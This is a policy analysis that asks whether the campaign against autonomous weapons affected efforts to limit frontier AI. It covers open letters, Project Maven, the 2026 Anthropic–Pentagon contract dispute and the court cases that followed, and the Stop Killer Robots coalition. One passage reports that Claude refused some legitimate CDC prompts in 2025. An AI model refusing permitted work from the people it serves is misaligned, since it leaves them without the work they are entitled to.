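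Letters are a less reliable measure of what experts think, because they count only supporters. According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the first weapons letter by January 2016, so about 15% of its signers were from the field. In response to the pause letter, BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised a rival letter in July 2023 that rejected the doomsday predictions, and it called a pause unrealistic.

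*Why They're Worried* (2023) describes a survey of the pause letter's earliest signers, who signed for a wide range of reasons. It concludes that almost certainly not all of them were convinced that AI threatens human existence.

### What the letters changed

The weapons letters mainly drew attention to the issue. Sauer wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons had received wide media coverage, particularly since the previous year's letter. CCW parties agreed in December 2016 to set up the expert group, but 14 countries had already called for a ban and the talks were moving unusually fast for the CCW. The Dutch government's official publications site holds a copy of the founders' letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations*, so the letter reached officials, but this doesn't show that it persuaded them.

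The pause letter did not bring about a pause. The Decoder judged that it made headlines and started a debate but did not affect the industry's pace. The extinction statement had a more visible effect on politicians, perhaps because endorsing it required so little of them. Guterres cited such warnings from scientists within two weeks, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the statement appeared, although ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

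The red lines call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers have talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries, but governments had not reached that agreement by early December.

### Technique, leadership or new models?

FLI clearly got better at running open letters, but it did not learn the technique from the weapons campaign alone. It had already used one for general AI safety before that campaign, and scientists had been writing to governments for much longer. FLI's newsletter on the pause letter (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) included an item on the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition. In both of these 1945 documents, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb unsuccessfully urged the US government not to use it on Japan without warning.

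Shared leadership explains more, because the weapons letters and the frontier AI letters would have had much less in common without FLI and Russell. But these leaders were already worried about advanced AI when they began campaigning on autonomous weapons, as the independence account predicts.

The release of new models best explains the timing of the pause letter. FLI had been running open letters since 2015, but it asked labs to stop training larger models only after GPT-4 came out, and it used GPT-4 to define the limit. Nothing in Geneva that month would explain the change. FLI's weapons work probably helped by giving it contacts and a reputation among researchers, which may have brought the letter more signatures.

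The weapons campaign could have helped more if it had succeeded. When FLI listed technologies that society had paused, it had no treaty on autonomous weapons to cite. A ban agreed before 2023 would have been a recent example of governments limiting AI itself, the kind of precedent Aguirre had hoped for.

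## Did company limits on weapons use become limits on the models themselves?

No AI company is known to have limited its model training because of a dispute over weapons. Several have limited what armies may do with finished models, sometimes under pressure from their employees. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defied the US government to keep such a limit. In the same week it withdrew a promise to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind.

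### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied image-recognition software, and many of its employees learned of this only in 2018. Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. Maven was a decision-support system, because analysts still examined the footage, so the employees were objecting to more than the weapons Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban.

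The weapons campaign joined the protest after it had begun. ICRAC, which Noel Sharkey had helped found, published a letter supporting the employees, and hundreds of academics signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*.

Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles and promised to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still do other military work. Its researchers could make their image-recognition models as capable as they liked, provided the company didn't build them into a weapon.

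Google dropped its weapons promise after less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help to support national security. Google kept its policy on dangerous capabilities, and on the same day Google DeepMind published an updated version of its framework for severe risks from frontier models.

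### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely uncontested history of the dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts, according to DW. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

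In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put similar language into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

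Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

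Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation in March was narrower, applying only to work on national security systems. American forces were still using Claude in Iran hours after the announcement, according to press reports cited by Hiebert.

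### Should a supplier decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He argued that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, while nobody elected Amodei, and that a company that makes artillery shells doesn't get to approve their targets.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's most worrying example. He said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander could hardly wait for the company to answer if missiles were minutes away. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

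Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought restrictions on them beyond its usage policy. Hegseth's argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each mission, but weaker against one that states its terms before the sale, because the government can then buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

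"Any lawful use" also gives the executive branch wide discretion. The United States has no law against fully autonomous weapons, only the Pentagon's directive on human judgement, which Trump ordered updated in June. The appeal to democratic control would be more convincing if Congress had already decided which uses to permit.

Anthropic had different reasons for its two exceptions. It opposed mass surveillance of Americans on principle, but its main objection to fully autonomous weapons was reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to control them. He also said the weapons needed oversight and safeguards that did not exist.

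This is very different from the argument that a machine must never decide to kill a person. Like the argument from indiscriminate harm, this one weakens as the technology improves. It is even a reason to develop the technology further, because a better model would be one remedy for unreliability. Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted.

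Anthropic also defines autonomous weapons more narrowly than the campaign does. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", and called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He might class the loitering munition over the wooded road as partially autonomous, though the ICRC would call it an autonomous weapon.

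### OpenAI's deal and other companies' terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. It accepted the "any lawful use" standard but said it too had a red line on autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* judged that OpenAI's red lines looked thin on closer inspection. They looked thin because the contract language OpenAI published barred the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or the Pentagon's own policy already required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the restriction could shrink.

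OpenAI also relied on a technical restriction. It would provide its models only over the cloud, and its national security chief argued that an autonomous weapon has to run its software on board. Cloud-only access would keep the models out of a drone that has to work after the enemy jams its radio link, but it would not necessarily stop a model on a distant server from choosing targets for drones that still have a connection.

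The table compares the wording of several developers' rules. Those for ordinary customers can differ a good deal from those for governments.

| Rule | Operative words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon** | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Target lists that a person approves, and probably partially autonomous weapons |
| **OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, 2026** | "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" | Cases where neither law nor Pentagon policy requires human control |
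| **OpenAI's general policy, October 2025** | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Different terms in government contracts |
| **Google's AI principles, 2018** | No technology mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Other military work, and weapons too since Google removed the rule in 2025 |
| **Meta's licence for its Llama models** | No "military, warfare" uses | Use by US agencies and their contractors, which Meta allowed in November 2024 |

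Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side, signing a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Hiebert reports that the executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the Pentagon deal. Google's employees had achieved more in 2018, when their company gave up the contract. By 2026 the Pentagon had several suppliers, so employees at one company had less power to deny it the technology.

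### A contract does not change the model

The California court described Anthropic's policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. If an officer had asked Claude to choose targets for a drone, that might have breached the contract, but Anthropic had no technical way to stop it. If the company had accepted Hegseth's clause, the Pentagon could have kept running the same model with fewer rules about its use.

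The dispute did not visibly slow Anthropic's work on new models either. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced its Mythos model. According to press reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

A developer can build a use limit into a model by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared similar refusals in war, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that fear as reasonable. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models that "remain trapped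 in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

A law requiring developers to train models to refuse to select human targets would technically be a limit on development, but a mild one, since a company could obey it and still train a model a hundred times larger. In this case, the government wanted the opposite: assurance that Claude would not refuse.

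### What the courts decided

The courts have ruled differently on two designations. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI, and that one of the designations was baseless.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law on government purchasing. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Five weeks later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full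 court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept limits on weapons. The California judge stressed that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. A victory could protect the company from further punishment, which might make other suppliers more willing to set terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

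### Bills about the Pentagon

The dispute led to proposals in Congress, but none of those described here would limit how a company trains a general-purpose model. On 4 March Representative Sam Liccardo forced a committee vote on stopping the Pentagon from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on risky technology, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). Two weeks later the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) announced a bill to ban the military from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorised it. The bill would also forbid using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

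The proposal that has advanced furthest is part of the annual defence bill. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, the weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These rules would affect how engineers design a weapon, including any AI model inside it, but would not stop a company from training a larger model. The same bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

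The House version is vaguer and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

In July members of both parties proposed a law that would require commanders, for its first five years, to verify every AI-generated target with a source that doesn't use AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that missile defences would be exempt. The rule seems to be a response to the strike on the school in Minab, but it might not have prevented the strike, because the outdated military database didn't use AI and so could have served as the verifying source.

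A fight with a frontier developer produced rules only for the Pentagon, which seems to support the confinement account. But no legislator is known to have given up a limit on training in exchange for those rules. Congress also has a reason to begin with the military, because it sets rules for the Pentagon in the defence bill every year.

### Who else took up the dispute?

Campaigners for a weapons treaty immediately used the dispute. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) appeared while the CCW's expert group was meeting in Geneva. It called the Pentagon's decision a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It urged governments to strengthen the draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not propose limits on frontier models.

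The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had more reason to connect the two subjects, because it wants limits on both. In an FLI statement, Max Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for their positions and argued that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy". His argument applies equally well to legal limits on training, since companies can rewrite their safety policies just as easily. But in that statement he asked only for laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

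Meredith Whittaker is better evidence that protesting military AI can lead to supporting limits on AI development. She helped organise the Maven protest at Google, and eight years later she endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. In between, however, she criticised prominent signers of the 2023 letters, so her work on Maven did not lead her directly to that position.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

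Anthropic already had a limit on development when the dispute began. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. The policy responded to what more capable models might do, whoever used them, so the campaign against autonomous weapons had little influence on it.

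On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that omitted the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a set of explicitly nonbinding safety goals.

Some people suspected that the Pentagon's demands and Anthropic's weaker safety policy were connected. Representative Valerie Foushee condemned both in the same statement. Her office's *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026) quotes her as troubled by reports that Anthropic was retreating "in the face of pressure" from Hegseth.

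Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. An executive said it made little sense to make such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These reasons are enough to explain the change. The Pentagon's known demands also concerned contract terms, and none mentioned a pause. But the talks had been going on for months by then, so the Pentagon's influence can't be ruled out.

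Anthropic kept its limit on weapons use despite a direct threat from the government, but did not hold to its limit on development, mostly because of competition. Google had done roughly the reverse a year earlier. If refusing to supply weapons tended to make a company more cautious about training, each company should have tightened or loosened both limits together. Neither did, which favours the view that the two kinds of limit are independent.

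## Did the weapons campaign widen public concern about AI or compete with it?

The weapons campaign might have helped the effort to limit frontier AI by making people more worried about AI in general, or hurt it by using up attention, money and diplomats' time. There is little evidence that either cause took much of these from the other. Stop Killer Robots has widened its concerns beyond weapons to include smart homes and targeted advertising, but it doesn't mention superintelligence in its main recent texts.

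### From killer robots to digital dehumanisation

In early 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2020 Campaigners Kit* (2020) said that the coalition's main goal, a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, "has not changed since its inception".

By early 2021, campaigners were using a broader vocabulary. Stop Killer Robots described autonomous killing in an article as "the ultimate manifestation of digital dehumanisation". The term means reducing people to data points and using the data to make decisions that harm them. Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023).

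Suppose border software compares a traveller's face and travel history with a profile and gives her a high risk score, so an officer turns her away without anyone considering who she is or why she is travelling. A weapon that matched her to a target profile would treat her the same way and then kill her. Human Rights Watch (2023) uses "automated harm" for cases where such a decision hurts somebody and no human takes responsibility for the mistake. It also applies the idea of digital dehumanisation to self-driving cars and medical diagnoses.

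Stop Killer Robots discusses many civilian technologies as well as weapons. Its *Emerging tech and AI* page covers smart homes, targeted advertising and police robot dogs, and places killer robots at the extreme end of the same trend. Other pages on its website deal with facial recognition, privacy in the home and AI art. After UN consultations in New York in May 2025, the campaign warned in *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* that autonomy in weapons would also affect policing and border control.

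The campaign adopted most of this vocabulary before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots weren't the reason. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the campaign's research team published a report on problems common to civilian and military AI. According to a summary by the news agency Pressenza, the researchers treated governments' concern about civilian AI as validation. At that point the campaign was drawing on the debate about civilian AI at least as much as it was contributing to it.

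The campaign later widened its formal mandate as well. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, executive director Nicole van Rooijen writes that the mandate now includes decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors". She describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with an algorithm making a person a target. She wants to break down the separation between civilian and military AI, but a treaty on autonomous weapons is still the main objective.

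The campaign's demands are narrower than its concerns. Stop Killer Robots' 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* warned that a weapons treaty "alone may not be enough" and asked for strong rules in civilian life too, but the legal instruments it called for all concerned the use of force.

### Silence on superintelligence

The annual report, the submission and the campaign's web page on emerging technology don't mention superintelligence, limits on training or human extinction. The campaign's representative didn't mention them either in her October 2025 speech to the General Assembly's First Committee (Stop Killer Robots, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025). FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence that same month.

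In its mission statement, the coalition proposes to counter "threats to humanity" with a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the phrase probably doesn't refer to extinction.

This is silence rather than opposition. None of these texts rejects limits on frontier AI, and individual campaigners may well support them.

The idea of digital dehumanisation also doesn't fit the main fears about frontier AI very well. It describes machines that do roughly what their owners want, at the expense of the people they sort into categories. People who fear losing control of a frontier model worry instead that it will stop doing what its owners want. And if a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, no software would have profiled the victims.

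The campaign's slogan, "Less autonomy. More humanity," could apply to an AI agent as easily as to a drone, but the campaign uses it about weapons that target people.

### Did weapons take up diplomats' time?

One version of the competition argument is that talks on autonomous weapons took up the time of diplomats who could have been discussing frontier AI. The UN calendar provides a rough test of this claim.

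| Meeting | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **New York consultations, May 2025** | Autonomous weapons | 2 days |
| **Informal exchange in Geneva, June 2026** | Military AI in general | 3 days |
| **Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026** | Civilian AI | 2 days |
| **Expert group's last session, August–September 2026** | Autonomous weapons | 5 days |

Autonomous weapons took up seven of these twelve days, and their share would be larger if the count included the expert group's earlier sessions and the review conference. But the weapons talks didn't stop governments from adding meetings on other subjects. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the exchange in June was the first UN gathering on military AI in general. The Global Dialogue was also new.

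If meetings on AI were competing for space, some should have disappeared. The General Assembly held no second round of the New York consultations in 2026, but the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic attributes this to opposition from some states, not to a crowded calendar.

Competition could be more serious for a small country whose only disarmament diplomat in Geneva must choose between meetings. It could also increase if governments merge their forums. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a patchwork of initiatives that the new UN exchanges might bring together. In a merged forum, autonomous weapons and targeting software would compete for the same meeting time. Frontier models in civilian use would probably still be discussed elsewhere.

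A related complaint is that weapons talks gave governments a narrow and easy way to appear active on AI. The campaign has made a similar complaint about voluntary summits on military AI. Before the February 2026 summit in Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected were not enough. A minister could sign such guidelines and tell voters that the government was dealing with AI.

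The same criticism could apply to the weapons talks, which have produced no binding rule in twelve years. But a government that only wanted to appear to be acting could just as easily have signed a voluntary declaration on frontier AI, as many governments did at Bletchley.

### Did fear of AGI draw researchers away?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues made the opposite complaint in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), writing that autonomous weapons had received "comparatively little attention of late" beside the risks of superintelligent AI. They thought the weapons deserved more attention because the danger was nearer and predicting it required fewer assumptions about future technology.

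They fear, as the campaign did in 2013, that autonomous weapons will make leaders more willing to go to war. If the weapons halved the deaths in a typical war from 10,000 to 5,000, but leaders started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise to 15,000. Better weapons would make this problem worse, because they would let armies replace more soldiers.

The paper's abstract and introduction assert the gap in attention without measuring it. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that anyone stopped working on weapons. For example, if 100 researchers studied weapons and 50 studied AGI, and a few years later the numbers were 120 and 600, the share studying weapons would have fallen from two-thirds to one-sixth even though more people were studying them.

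Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite FLI and Yoshua Bengio for the concerns that had received more attention. Neither is a clear example of competition, since FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015 and Bengio signed the 2018 pledge.

The conflict over policy is clearer. The four researchers warn that a public backlash against the weapons could lead to restrictions on AI research in general. To prevent this, they want governments to regulate research on weapons and military datasets and leave civilian hardware and models mostly alone. A researcher who agreed with them would become more worried about weapons and less willing to support a cap on training.

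Press coverage could show whether attention moved from autonomous weapons to frontier AI. *The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its media problems* (Tschersich, 2018) developed two coding schemes for analysing newspaper discourse around the campaign. The study appeared four years before ChatGPT, so it can only serve as a baseline. Researchers would need to apply the same method to later articles and also count articles on frontier AI. A fall in the number of weapons stories would suggest competition, but a fall only in their share of AI coverage might not.

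Money is easier to compare, because a franc given to one campaign can't also go to another. Stop Killer Robots began operating as an independent Swiss association in August 2025. By the end of the year it had taken in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent about 480,000, including 111,000 on media and communications and 106,000 on staff, according to its annual report. Most of its funding came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. The accounts don't identify the original donors, so they can't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on frontier AI.

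A drop in donations wouldn't prove competition either. The Harvard clinic, citing research on American aid cuts, reports that the funding available to humanitarian organisations worldwide fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. The coalition still grew by about 10% in 2025, to 301 organisations in 76 countries. That growth is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that AGI was drawing supporters away, although joining a coalition takes much less commitment than funding one.

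### The risks of a wider campaign

Stop Killer Robots has good reasons to avoid the subject of superintelligence. Its members joined to campaign for one treaty. The nine organisations on its steering committee include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, whose expertise and supporters differ. A group that works on landmines may have no view on how frontier AI models are trained. A digital rights group may suspect that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, as some critics of the 2023 letters argued. If the coalition adopted a position on superintelligence, some members might leave, and others might spend months arguing about probabilities that nobody can verify.

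The campaign spent years answering the charge that killer robots were science fiction. It can now point to weapons in production and to software that armies already use to find targets. If its representatives also warned the CCW about superintelligence, diplomats who oppose a treaty could use that more speculative danger to discredit the evidence about autonomous weapons.

Some of these risks have shrunk since 2023. Guterres and the heads of leading AI companies now warn about losing control of AI, so a campaigner who repeated those warnings would sound less eccentric than in 2013. The campaign's members also don't have to agree about extinction to agree that people should be able to stop a machine. Whether they worry about civilian deaths or runaway AI, they could support a rule against deploying any system its operators can't shut down, including drones and agents running on a company's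 servers.

A joint campaign could reach more people and share costs at a time when money is short. Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, suggested to the Harvard clinic that humanitarian disarmament might be linked to other movements "to strengthen us all". The clinic gives the racial justice and environmental movements as examples of suitable partners, but doesn't mention organisations that want limits on frontier AI.

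### The joint statement of June 2026

The campaign joined a wider alliance on AI in 2026, mainly with human rights and digital rights groups. On 16 June, during the UN exchange on military AI, the groups published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (Amnesty International, 2026), which asked companies and governments to halt the supply of AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* lists Stop Killer Robots among the signatories, along with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights.

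The statement brings the campaign closer to frontier AI than its treaty proposals do, because the groups want states to stop using large language models in military targeting. They also doubt that having a human approve each target is enough. If governments complied, no army could use a model such as Claude to help choose what to bomb, but the demand would limit the use and supply of these models, not their development.

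One supporter, Giulio Coppi of Access Now, went a little further and said that AI companies' technology should be designed to avoid and reduce risks to civilians "or not be developed at all". He was comparing the technology with other military systems, and his condition for developing it concerned civilian safety rather than how capable a model may become.

After the Geneva conference in November, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "We must take the issue elsewhere". It also continued its separate campaigns on advanced AI.

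### The effect of chatbots

Public concern about AI rose after 2022, when hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. The campaign directly reaches far fewer people. An exhibition on AI in Asunción, Paraguay, one of the public events it highlighted in 2025, drew just over 200. Films and press coverage reach many more, but the campaign very likely shaped opinion less than chatbots people used every day.

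The weapons campaign might have made people readier to worry about AI in general. Someone who had heard for years that machines should not decide whom to kill might have been more suspicious of ChatGPT. The effect would be easiest to detect in polls taken before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, by comparing countries where the campaign was active with similar countries where it was not. Chatbots, the letters from AI researchers and reports of targeting software in Gaza all reached the public within about eighteen months after that date, and national polls can't show how much each contributed to public concern.

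An experiment could test the two accounts more directly. Researchers could give half of a random sample an article about autonomous weapons and the other half an article about something unrelated, then ask everyone whether governments should limit the training of powerful AI models. Higher support among those who read about weapons would suggest that the issue widens concern about AI, and lower support would suggest that it competes with that concern. Participants would already know about chatbots, though, so the result might not hold for the public that first heard of killer robots in 2013.
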